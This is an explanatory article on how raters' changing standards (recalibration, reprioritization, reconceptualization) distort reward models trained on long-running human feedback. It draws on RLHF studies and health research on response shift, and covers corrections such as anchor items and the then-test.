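# Response shift and drifting rater standards in long-running human feedback

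## What it means for a rater's standard to change

Response shift is a change in people's reported scores that happens at least partly because they have changed how they judge the thing being measured. Health researchers study it in patients who rate their own pain, fatigue or quality of life repeatedly during an illness. Examination boards deal with a closely related problem called rater drift, a systematic change over time in how a person rates. For example, an examiner might mark more strictly in the second week than in the first.

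AI developers also depend on ratings. They pay people or invite users to judge a model's answers, then use the judgments to train the next model and to decide whether it is better than the last. A large project collects these judgments over months or years. If raters come to mean something different by "good" in that time, the dataset will combine labels from different months that describe different qualities.

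### From a human judgment to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that predicts how people would judge the answer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is the only source of feedback in this last step, so the language model is trained toward whatever standard the collected preferences reflect.

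*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example of this loop. The team wanted a model that writes short summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The team trained a reward model on these choices, trained the summarizing model against it, sent fresh summaries from the improved model back to the labellers, and repeated the process. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the resulting model's summary to the one the post's writer had supplied. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

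Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that a judge prefers one of them. If answer i has score rᵢ and answer j has score rⱼ, then

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training fits the scores to the choices people made. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability was 88%, and 2.13 if it was 12%.

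The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues had to choose one, and they shifted the scale so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. A reward model fitted only to comparisons has no threshold separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

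Training relies less on human labels than it did then. Language models now write most of the example answers and supply much of the feedback. According to Lambert, though, the leading laboratories still guard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still produce the ground truth for evaluations.

### Scores and choices

A rater gives a comparative verdict by choosing the better of two items seen together, and an absolute verdict by judging one item, or all the items shown, against a standard held in mind. Absolute verdicts include a mark from 1 to 5, a thumbs-up, and the complaint that both answers are bad.

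*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a small model of voting on Chatbot Arena to separate a voter's standard from the quality the voter perceives. On this public website, a visitor reads answers from two anonymous AI models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In the paper's model, each voter has a threshold, the lowest quality they find acceptable. If the better answer falls below the threshold, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter picks the better one. Suppose a voter perceives two answers as worth 6 and 4 out of 10. With a threshold of 5, the voter picks the first answer, but if the threshold rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad", even though the answers and their order haven't changed.

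A moving threshold therefore changes absolute verdicts directly but should mostly leave comparative ones unchanged. It may still affect comparative verdicts because fewer comparisons end in a choice when the threshold is higher, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the remaining comparisons resemble those that dropped out. Chen and colleagues instead base their prediction of a stable ranking on psychological theory, which holds that a rater can choose between two answers on the screen without remembering a standard.

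Training data often mix comparative and absolute verdicts. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, annotators made a comparative verdict by choosing the better of two answers, then graded the gap as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". For safety data, they also made an absolute verdict by marking whether each answer was safe. The grade lies somewhere between the two, since a person needs some remembered scale to tell "slightly better" from "better". Meta also used the grades in training, teaching the reward model to score two answers further apart when the annotator reported a wider gap.

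### Three ways a standard can change

The definition of response shift now in use among many health researchers comes from Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*. They distinguish observed change, meaning change in the questionnaire scores, from target change, meaning change in whatever the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Response shift occurs when target change does not fully explain observed change. In their notation, with ψ₁ and ψ₂ standing for distributions, this is the case when

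ψ₁(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ₂(observed change | target change, other variables)

Suppose several people's health has changed by the same amount. If another fact about them, such as how they have adapted to their illness, still helps predict how much their scores changed, the scores reflect something besides health.

Recalibration is a change in a rater's internal standard, so that the same quality gets a different score. Vanier and colleagues describe a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then has renal colic, which is far more painful than anything they have felt before. They can now imagine worse pain than they could before, so they rate the same back pain at 3. The change in the pain itself (target change) is zero, but the change in its score (observed change) is minus two. A doctor who saw only the scores would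 conclude that the back had improved.

Votes on Chatbot Arena seem to show the same change in people who rate AI answers. Chen and colleagues found fourteen pairs of unchanged models that visitors had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and overall from 15.5% to 23.3%. This is probably because voters had used better models in the meantime, much as the patient had experienced worse pain. Voters may also have started to read more closely and notice more flaws, and it is impossible to distinguish this from a higher threshold using the votes alone.

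Reprioritization is a change in how much each aspect counts towards the overall judgment. When rating their quality of life, a person left with permanent motor deficits by a car crash may come to weigh friendships and social life more heavily than physical functioning. Labellers' priorities can shift too. Stiennon and colleagues asked theirs to consider six qualities in a summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities higher on the list were to count for more, but labellers had no firm rules for trading one against another and were expected to learn this through practice. A labeller who has found invented details in several fluent summaries might start to put accuracy above clarity. Given a clear summary with a small error and a clumsy one with no errors, this labeller might choose the first in January and the second in June. Reprioritization can therefore change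 judgments even when labellers compare summaries instead of scoring them.

Reconceptualization is a change in what a person takes the judged quality to include. A patient who has been through a depressive disorder may come to count exhaustion as part of mental health, after earlier thinking of it as physical. Something similar could happen to raters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Meta in which annotators ranked replies from chatbots built for social conversation by how engaging they were. An annotator who has read a thousand such replies may notice the same phrases recurring across conversations, which a newcomer could not, and begin to count that repetition as part of what makes a reply dull.

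Earlier definitions of response shift included these three changes. Vanier and colleagues instead treat them as explanations of how response shift happens, so a researcher can first establish the discrepancy and then argue about its cause.

Raters of AI answers are easier to study than patients in one respect. Only the patient can feel the back pain, so nobody else can confirm that it stayed the same. But an AI answer is text, so a developer can store it and show it again a year later, knowing that target change is zero. An unchanged item that is judged at different times to check whether the standard has moved is called an anchor item.

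### Four things that look like a changed standard

Scores and target can differ even if no rater's standard has moved. Vanier and colleagues list rival explanations that researchers have to exclude before concluding that a standard has changed, and four of them matter most in long-running feedback on AI systems.

Random inconsistency is the most common kind of variation in ratings. People disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments, especially over close calls. In the summarization project, two labellers who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. This inconsistency has no direction, so combining several people's judgments of the same item reduces it. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but it would not correct a drift that all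 three labellers shared.

The average rating can also move because the pool of raters changes, even if no individual rater does. Research on online reviews, which Chen and colleagues summarize, attributes the falling ratings of some unchanged products to early buyers' tendency to like a product more than later buyers do. The pool can change in annotation projects too. Meta added annotators as the Llama 2 work went on, and Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their weakest labellers. Following the same raters over time shows whether individuals have changed.

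Ratings may change because the items or the questions are different. In the Llama 2 project, annotators wrote simple prompts at first and moved on to complex ones by design. Instructions change too. One version of Meta's social chatbot used far too many emojis, and Nie and colleagues adjusted the annotation guidelines in response. An annotator who marks down emojis after such a change is following the developers' new instructions. The order or wording of questions can also shift answers, so the effect of a redesigned rating page may be mistaken for a change in the rater's standard.

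Finally, the thing being judged may have changed. Providers update models without changing the product name, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that compared two versions of ChatGPT's underlying model, released three months apart in 2023, and found large differences in how they handled some tasks. Complaints about a decline could therefore be accurate. With patients, the change can be less obvious. Someone who copes with illness by seeking support may end up less tired, and their lower fatigue score then reflects a real improvement, even though it began with a psychological adjustment.

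### Why long projects are exposed

All four of these tend to happen together in a long project because the reward model needs new comparisons as the language model improves. A reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, so its accuracy can drop quickly when the language model's answers change. Meta's team therefore gathered new preferences on the latest version of Llama 2-Chat before each round of training. They collected 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept this practice for its next generation and made the prompts harder after each round as the model improved.

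The date of a label and the version of the model it judges therefore change together. Over the 14 batches of comparisons collected for *Llama 2*, the share graded "negligibly better / unsure" rose steeply. Meta attributes this to improved models, which left annotators choosing between two good answers. That probably explains a large part of the rise. But the annotators had also gained experience, new ones had joined, and the prompts had become harder. If annotators had become more reluctant to call a small difference "better", the share would have risen in the same way. Whether the work itself has this effect is unsettled, and Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences as one of the field's open questions.

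Meta's social chatbots went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and Nie and colleagues report how well reward models trained up to one date predicted annotators' later choices. On stored conversations, each reward model matched 72–74% of choices in the newest batch it had trained on, but only 56–62% in batches collected afterwards. On live conversations, accuracy on later batches was 50–55%, barely better than guessing. New chatbot behaviour could account for the whole drop, but in principle new habits among the annotators could too.

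A final reward model, trained on all the batches together, reached roughly 74–75% on each batch of stored conversations. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels stayed compatible, and credit their decision to keep the annotation guidelines nearly constant. The result does count against gross contradictions between batches, but it is a weak test for drift. The batches contained different conversations, so a reward model could learn one set of priorities for the older replies and another for the newer ones. The two sets would conflict only on an anchor item, a pair of replies that annotators had judged both early and late.

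## How a changed standard alters what a model learns

A simple formula is enough to work out what each kind of change does to a reward model. Suppose that a rater at time t gives answer i the score

scoreᵢₜ = aₜ + wₜ₁xᵢ₁ + wₜ₂xᵢ₂ + … + noise

Each x measures one feature of the answer, such as its helpfulness or brevity, and each w is the weight the rater puts on that feature at the time. The term aₜ is the rater's leniency towards all answers, so a stricter rater has a lower aₜ. The noise is random inconsistency. Recalibration changes aₜ, reprioritization changes the weights, and reconceptualization gives weight to a feature that had none. Real raters may not add up features so neatly, but the formula makes the consequences of each change easy to calculate.

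### Why a shift in severity cancels in comparisons

When a rater compares answers A and B at the same moment, the choice depends on the difference between their scores:

score of A − score of B = wₜ₁(xA₁ − xB₁) + wₜ₂(xA₂ − xB₂) + … + noise

Both scores contain aₜ, so subtracting one from the other removes it. British examination boards have used this fact since the 1990s to check that a grade from one board is worth the same as a grade from another. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, describes the older procedure, in which examiners held their own board's standard in mind and judged whether each candidate's script was above, at or below it. The result depended on how strict each examiner was. In the newer procedure, examiners pick the better of two scripts, and the same subtraction removes their strictness.

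However, the weights stay in the formula. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) therefore say in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that a judge's bias doesn't matter as long as the judges use shared criteria to perceive differences in quality. Ties are another complication because, as Bramley points out, examiners differ in how large a gap between two scripts they still count as equal. The boards therefore didn't allow ties, and some told examiners to toss a coin if they couldn't decide. If a rating page has a tie button, a rater's standard can still shift even though the rater is comparing.

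An absolute verdict has no second score to cancel out aₜ, so when aₜ falls, some acceptances become rejections. The same change can also affect a dataset of comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) let annotators mark "neither response is valid" instead of choosing, and excluded those judgments from the data. If annotators on a longer project became stricter, more of the difficult prompts would be excluded.

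Quality filters raise a similar problem. When preparing training data for Meta's social chatbots, Nie and colleagues generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward only if it reached a preset threshold. To help select replies, they also used a model that predicts whether a user will give a thumbs-up. If users became harder to please, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up would fall for the same reply, and a fixed cutoff on that chance would discard replies that had once passed.

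A reward model trained on comparisons is not affected by raters becoming harsher or more lenient overall, but its zero point is arbitrary, so retraining can move all its scores relative to the cutoff. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged 0, much as the summarization project had. Reusing the same human-written answers after each retraining would keep the zero tied to a fixed reference.

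### Recalibration can hide an improvement

Suppose a model's early answers have a quality of 5, and its answers some months later have a quality of 6. Meanwhile, the raters' standard rises by one point, so aₜ falls from 0 to −1. The early answers score 5 + 0 = 5, and the later ones score 6 − 1 = 5. A reward model fitted to the pooled scores learns to give the improvement no extra reward. If the later answers were better because they had fewer factual errors, the next round of training would not reward accuracy.

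Training on scores is still competitive with training on preferences. Wang and colleagues compared reward models trained to predict helpfulness scores with reward models trained on preferences between the same answers. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, the score-trained model reached 93.0% and a standard preference-trained Bradley–Terry model reached 91.5%. Training on scores first and preferences afterwards gave 93.7%. The study didn't test for drift, but a model trained the same way on scores from several years would absorb any change in aₜ.

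Developers could try to remove aₜ by subtracting one score from another that the same rater gave in the same sitting. But in early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that preferences derived from scores were poor training data for Bradley–Terry models. A five-point scale is coarse. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

The reward model can learn part of the hidden improvement if raters keep scoring old answers. Suppose they give 100 early scores, all to old answers, and 100 later scores, half to old answers and half to new ones. The old answers scored 5 in the early period but now score 4, while the new ones score 5. The old answers therefore average 4.67 across both periods, and the reward model learns that the new ones are better by a third of a point. If developers also supplied the period of each score, the model could learn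 the full one-point difference from the later scores.

Direct comparisons in the later period would also reveal the one-point gap, because raters would have a 73% chance of choosing the new answer. But some comparisons have to pair an old answer with a new one. If raters only compare answers from the same generation, adding a constant to every new answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Their choices then don't show how much better the new generation is, and the reward model has to infer it from features the two generations share.

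### Reprioritization can produce a standard that nobody held

Even when raters compare answers instead of scoring them, a change in how they weight different qualities can change which answer they prefer. Suppose answer A has helpfulness 2 and brevity 0, and answer B has helpfulness 1 and brevity 2. Early raters give helpfulness a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.2, so A is worth 2 to them and B 1.4, and A has about a 65% chance of winning. Later raters use weights of 0.5 and 0.7, so A is worth 1 and B 1.9, and A's chance falls to 29%.

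Pooling equal numbers of early and later choices gives A 47% of the votes. The reward model reproduces this by scoring A 0.13 points below B, although early raters put A 0.6 points ahead and later raters put it 0.9 points behind. Training on this near tie would barely push a language model towards either the fuller or the shorter answer, even though raters had a clear preference in both periods.

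The result also depends on how many labels come from each period. With three early labels for every later one, A gets 56% of the votes and moves ahead of B. In the *Llama 2* project, the last weekly batch was about 45 times the size of the first, so if the annotators' weights changed, the earliest standard would have had very little influence on a simple pool of the labels.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't correct for a changed standard, because averaging removes only random inconsistency. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same argument about averaging to raters whose choices depend on their current state, such as stress from distressing material, but they propose this effect without measuring it. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) say that ordinary training treats changed preferences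 as label noise, and they propose giving older comparisons less weight.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a more general result about pooled comparisons. They call anything that influences raters but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", and give the date of a comparison as an example. With hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. A model fitted to scores instead learns each answer's average value.

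These two rules can produce different winners. Suppose 60% of labels come from a period when raters value A one point above B, and 40% from a period when they value A three points below B. If raters always choose the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and ranks first. But A's average value is 0.6 points lower than B's, so a model fitted to scores ranks B first. The proof assumes that developers draw pairs uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers. A project that keeps replacing old answers with new ones breaks this assumption, so its reward model may follow neither rule exactly.

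### Reconceptualization leaves early labels silent

Suppose that raters of a chatbot begin to count stock phrases as a fault. Two replies are identical except that one contains a stock phrase. Early raters give the phrase no weight, so they choose each reply half the time. Later raters give it a weight of −1 and choose the reply containing it only 27% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of early and later ratings gives 38%, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.47, less than half the later raters' penalty.

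The early 50% could mean that the raters noticed the stock phrase and didn't mind it, or that they never noticed it. This ambiguity makes old labels harder to repair than after reprioritization. In the data Wang and colleagues used, annotators had scored every answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If raters later changed their priorities among these five, a developer could combine the stored scores using the new weights. But the data has no score for stock phrases, so if raters began to care about them, someone would have to label the old answers again.

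Recording likely faults from the start reduces this risk. Nie and colleagues changed many of their annotation questions as the product developed, but consistently asked whether a reply was "templated", meaning it repeated a pattern found across replies or conversations.

### Restoring the lost point with an anchor item

A stored early answer can undo the damage in the recalibration example. Raters who once gave it 5 now give it 4. The answer hasn't changed, so the one-point fall measures the change in aₜ. Subtracting the anchor's change from the apparent improvement gives

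corrected improvement = (5 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 1

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports a correction of this kind. AI-generated research ideas scored 0.29 points higher in a second wave of human ratings than in the first, but an unchanged human-written idea, used as an anchor, gained 0.44 points. Subtracting the anchor's gain from 0.29 gives −0.15, so the apparent improvement disappears. Because there is only one anchor, anything peculiar to that idea affects the whole correction.

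The calculation assumes that the shift is common to all items. Chen and colleagues tested this with eighteen unchanged models on Chatbot Arena, where "both are bad" votes on such models had risen, although the ranking held steady in 2024. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that shift from the model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Most of the shift was therefore common, but three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend.

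Random inconsistency also limits how precisely anchors can measure a shift. If a single rating has a standard deviation of one point, the change between two ratings of an anchor has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the shift in the example. Averaging over 50 anchors reduces this to 0.2 points, and over 200 to 0.1.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows how much detection depends on the number of anchors and the frequency of re-scoring. The study used an AI model as the judge and answers with stored human ratings as anchors, then replaced the judge with a newer version that was more lenient by up to 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and a re-scoring after every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on a set of chatbot answers. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring after every twenty answers, it detected the change in 4 of 60. Frequent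 checking also needs a suitable statistical test, because an ordinary significance test, repeated after every new anchor score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

### Why changed weights need several different anchors

Even a perfectly precise anchor can mislead when weights change. The table applies the early and later weights from the reprioritization example to answers A and B and to a third answer, C, with the raters' general leniency fixed at zero.

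| Anchor | Helpfulness | Brevity | Early score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | +0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

A developer with only A would conclude that raters had become a full point stricter. One with only B would conclude that they had become more lenient, and one with only C would conclude that nothing had happened.

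The three anchors together give the right answer. B has one more unit of brevity than C and is otherwise the same, so the half point it gained means that the weight on brevity rose by 0.5. A has one more unit of helpfulness than C and one less of brevity, and its score fell by a point relative to C's. The change in brevity's weight accounts for half of that fall, so the weight on helpfulness dropped by 0.5. These two changes cancel in C, and C's score stayed the same, so general leniency didn't change.

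With K features, there are K changes in weight and one change in leniency to find, which requires at least K + 1 anchors. The features also have to vary independently across the anchors, because ten long, helpful answers with the same balance of features would be little more useful than one. Random inconsistency in the ratings raises the number further. If raters compare pairs of anchors instead, leniency cancels out and K suitably varied pairs are enough. Fifty choices between A and B in each period would usually distinguish a 65% preference from a 29% one, but detecting smaller changes would take many more choices.

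If raters have started to consider a feature that nobody recorded, the ratings of some anchors will change in ways that the known features can't explain. Bramley describes a similar check on examiners. An examiner who often prefers scripts that the other examiners' choices rank lower probably has a different idea of what makes a script good.

The scores for each criterion need their own correction. When Li instructed the same AI judge to mark more strictly, the average score it gave for helpfulness fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average for verbosity rose by 0.03. Adding 0.15 back to the scores for every criterion would have inflated the verbosity scores.

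### How anchors fail

Raters may remember an anchor. Bramley warns that examiners are likely to recognize scripts they have already seen. A rater who remembers scoring an answer 5 may give it the same score again to be consistent, even while marking new answers more strictly. The anchor would then show no shift, so the developer would make no correction.

Hiding anchors among new items reduces this problem if there are enough anchors. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers on language technology, included 80 hidden repeats for each of two annotators. One annotator labelled 5.6% of items from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Among the repeats, two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way. A rise of 4.4 percentage points would change only three or four of 80 labels, so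 the repeats could neither confirm nor rule out a change in the annotator's standard.

As a second safeguard, the same study presented the items in random order. Any drift then affected every group of papers about equally, so it distorted comparisons between groups less than the overall rate of "annoying" labels. Developers can do something similar by mixing stored answers with new ones in every rating session.

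Anchors also become outdated. An answer that already has the lowest possible score can't fall when standards rise, and an answer about current events may become wrong. Li recommends refreshing the anchor set periodically. Raters should judge the old and new anchors together before the old ones are dropped, since otherwise there is no way to link scores from the two sets. Each replacement adds some error. If each adds an independent error of 0.1 points, four replacements have a combined error of 0.2 points.

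Finally, an anchor's score can depend on the items around it. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) studied listeners' tendency to use the whole scale, whatever range of quality they hear. They ran a series of listening tests, each time narrowing the selection further to the better speech systems.

Suppose raters always give the worst AI answer in a session a 1 and the best a 5. In an early session where answers range in quality from 2 to 6, an anchor answer of quality 4 scores 3. In a later session where they range from 4 to 6, the same anchor scores 1, while an answer of quality 6 scores 5 in both sessions. Adding the anchor's two lost points to every later score would raise the best answer to 7 on a five-point scale. A developer would need anchors across the whole range of quality to notice that the scale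 had stretched.

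## Patients who re-judge their earlier health

A patient's earlier health can't serve as an anchor item, so health researchers use substitutes. The best known is the then-test, in which patients rate their earlier health again, from memory, using their current standard. The method began in evaluations of training courses, where people's scores sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the course's apparent effect.

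### From training courses to illness

In 1976 the organizational researchers Golembiewski and colleagues distinguished three things a change in self-reported scores could mean. Suppose employees rate how openly their team communicates, before and after a workshop. If the team has become more open and the employees use the scale as before, the change in scores is alpha change. If the employees met a much franker team at the workshop and now give the same openness a lower score, part of the change in scores is beta change. If they now count disagreeing with the boss as part of openness, they have redefined what they are rating, which is gamma change.

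Vanier and colleagues trace the current vocabulary back to this scheme. Beta change became recalibration, and later researchers split gamma change into reprioritization and reconceptualization. Golembiewski also argued that researchers must rule out or control for gamma and beta change before they look for alpha change, because a difference between two scores means little if respondents have changed how they use the scale or how they understand what it measures.

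Howard and colleagues found that participants in an Air Force communication skills course rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards than before, although the organizers had hoped the course would make them less so. Yet in interviews the participants said the course had done them good. In 1979 Howard's team explained the contradiction as a "response shift": the course had taught people to notice their own dogmatism, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard. At the start they "did not know what they did not know", as the article *Retrospective Pretest* puts it. The course may also really have made people more dogmatic while leaving them pleased with it, and the scores and interviews alone can't rule this out.

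To address this, the team asked people who had finished a course to rate again how they had been before it. They then checked whether the gap between the original and retrospective ratings was larger among trained people than in a control group. Untrained people misremember too, so a gap that appears in both groups probably isn't due to the training.

Sprangers and Schwartz brought these two lines of work together in 1999 to explain puzzling results in medicine. People with life-threatening diseases often reported that their quality of life was stable or even improving, and patients' own assessments disagreed with clinical measures of their health. In Sprangers and Schwartz's model, a change in health such as a diagnosis prompts people to cope, for example by comparing themselves with others who are worse off. Their personality and circumstances affect how they cope. Coping may change what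 they mean by a good quality of life, and so change their rating. If they're still dissatisfied, the process starts again.

Vanier and colleagues quote a patient as saying, "Things you consider terrible at first don't seem so terrible later on." This could mean that the patient's life had improved or that they had become less demanding. A higher questionnaire score could also mean either.

### How the then-test works

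Rees, Clarke and colleagues (2005), in *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer*, used the then-test with 55 patients and 43 of their partners. Interviewers visited them at home within a week of the diagnosis, and again three and six months later. One part of the questionnaire measured general distress about the cancer, and higher scores meant more distress.

At the first visit, patients' average distress was 4.4. This is the pretest. At three months it was 3.2, which is the posttest. In the same sitting, patients then filled in the questionnaire again for how they had been at the first visit. The interviewers stressed that they wanted a new judgment and not a recollection of the old answers. This re-rating, the then-test, averaged 5.4. The three scores give

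usual change = posttest − pretest = 3.2 − 4.4 = −1.2

response shift = then-test − pretest = 5.4 − 4.4 = +1.0

adjusted change = posttest − then-test = 3.2 − 5.4 = −2.2

The calculation is the same as the anchor-item correction, except that it uses a remembered state instead of a stored answer. If patients remembered their earlier distress correctly, the extra point came from a change in their standard, and their distress fell nearly twice as much as the usual comparison suggests.

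At six months, patients and partners re-rated how they had been at three months. The table gives the averages for both periods. Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding and missed visits.

| Group and period | Pretest | Posttest | Then-test | Usual change | Response shift | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, months 0–3 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −2.2 |
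| Patients, months 3–6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | −2.2 |
| Partners, months 0–3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 9.2 | −1.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Partners, months 3–6 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | +0.7 | +2.6 | −1.8 |

The correction can reverse a result. Partners' distress seemed to rise slightly between the third and sixth months, but according to their own re-rating it fell by 1.8 points. Rees and colleagues had tentatively predicted that partners would show no shift, reasoning that having the disease is what changes a person's standard. But the partners' shift was at least as large as the patients'. Perhaps a husband's diagnosis is enough to change a wife's standard. However, the study had no comparison group of couples unaffected by cancer, so the then-test may also have captured an effect that occurs whenever people look back.

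Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, found a larger effect in a study of 171 patients who had surgery to reconstruct a knee ligament. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is best, patients rated their knee symptoms at 64.4 before surgery and 79.3 a year after it. At one year, they also re-rated their symptoms before surgery, this time at 49.2. The improvement was about 15 points measured from the original rating and about 30 measured from the revised one. For sport, the revised rating was only about two points below the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

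### Changed standard or faulty memory?

The adjusted change is only as accurate as the patient's memory of the earlier state. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) illustrates this with an imaginary patient called Bill, who sees his doctor six months after a prostate operation. Bill rates his health at 5 out of 10 and says that six months ago he would have been a 9. His file shows that he said 3 at the time, partly because he was very anxious, which he has since forgotten. Bill's health has improved by two points according to the usual calculation but worsened by four according to the then-test.

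McPhail and Haines added a third question to separate forgetting from a changed standard. They studied 101 older patients whose median hospital stay was 38 days. At admission, the patients rated their health at an average of 63.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. At discharge, they rated their current health, re-rated their health at admission, and said what they thought they had answered at admission. The averages were 72.5 for current health, 45.7 for the re-rating and 47.5 for the remembered answer.

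The re-rating was 17.5 points below the original score. But patients also remembered their original score as 15.7 points lower than it was, which left only 1.8 points to be explained by a changed standard. McPhail and Haines concluded that recall bias could explain much of the disagreement between the then-test and the usual calculation.

This conclusion depends on treating a wrong guess about the old score as a failure of memory, when a changed standard could also cause it. Suppose a patient correctly remembers that on admission they could walk only as far as the bathroom. They scored this 63 at the time, but after several weeks of recovery they would score it 46. Asked for their original score, they may recall the walk to the bathroom, judge it by their new standard and guess 47. McPhail and Haines's calculation would count almost all of the difference between 63 and 46 as recall bias,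 although the patient had forgotten nothing about their health. It counts a changed standard only to the extent that patients know their standard has changed.

Vanier and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how recall bias relates to response shift. Howard's team saw recall bias as a rival explanation to rule out, while Collins and colleagues saw it as a sign of response shift, because people who now use the scale differently can't reconstruct their old ratings. Both interpretations fit the results of *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients* (2020), which found that recall bias and response shift were closely related, with an agreement of 0.68 (1 would be perfect).

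Better evidence comes from studies that checked memory separately. Rees and colleagues describe work by Ahmed and colleagues with stroke patients, who completed a checklist testing how well they remembered their earlier abilities. Patients with good memories still showed large shifts, while those with poor memories gave more variable answers. Stroke patients also re-rated their earlier state as worse, but a control group did not. This is hard to explain by forgetting alone, although a stroke could change how people remember.

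Marmura and colleagues had earlier interviewed some knee patients and shown them their original scores after they had given new ones. The patients generally didn't blame their memory or accept the old score as the correct one. They explained that the injury and recovery had given them new experiences to compare with. This counts against simple forgetting, but the patients gave these reasons only after seeing the discrepancy, and people can often find a reason for a difference once someone points it out.

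Random error in recall also complicates results about individuals. In the knee study, Marmura and colleagues counted a shift as meaningful only if it was larger than 10 points. On the symptom scale, 75% of patients had a shift that large after a year. In most cases they re-rated their earlier symptoms as worse, which suggests a systematic effect. On the sport scale, however, 32% shifted by more than 10 points in one direction and 27% in the other, a balanced pattern that inconsistent answers alone could produce.

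### Working out the past from expected change

People may also answer a then-test without relying much on memory. According to the implicit theory of change, people estimate how they used to be by starting from how they are now and adjusting for how much they believe they have changed. Suppose someone rates their skill at 6 both before and after a useless course. If they assume that courses help by about two points, they will put their earlier skill at 4. The then-test would falsely show a two-point improvement and a two-point response shift.

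The prostate cancer results are consistent with this account. At both follow-ups, patients rated their earlier distress 2.2 points higher than their current distress, but the ratings they gave at the time had fallen by only 1.2 points in the first period and 0.6 in the second. A belief that they were improving steadily would produce a constant gap. The constant gap may be a coincidence, though, since the partners' gap shrank from 2.7 to 1.8 points.

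In *How peoples’ ratings of dental implant treatment change over time?* (2020), 98 patients re-rated their earlier health as better, on average, than they had first reported. Their average score for problems with their mouth and teeth was 36.4 before treatment and 12.7 afterwards, and they re-rated the earlier state at 32.4. The adjustment reduced the improvement from 23.7 points to 19.7. Patients who simply assumed that treatment had helped them should consistently remember their earlier state as worse than they had reported, so an expectation of benefit can't explain this shift, though it may have made the shift smaller.

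The order of the questions doesn't seem to matter much either. *Item response theory and factor analysis* (Anota, Bascoul-Mollevi and colleagues, 2014) describes a study that randomized whether 381 women with confirmed or suspected breast cancer rated their current or their earlier state first. An earlier analysis had found no effect of the order. This is only weak evidence against the implicit theory, because a person can think about their current health before answering a question about the past, even when that question comes first.

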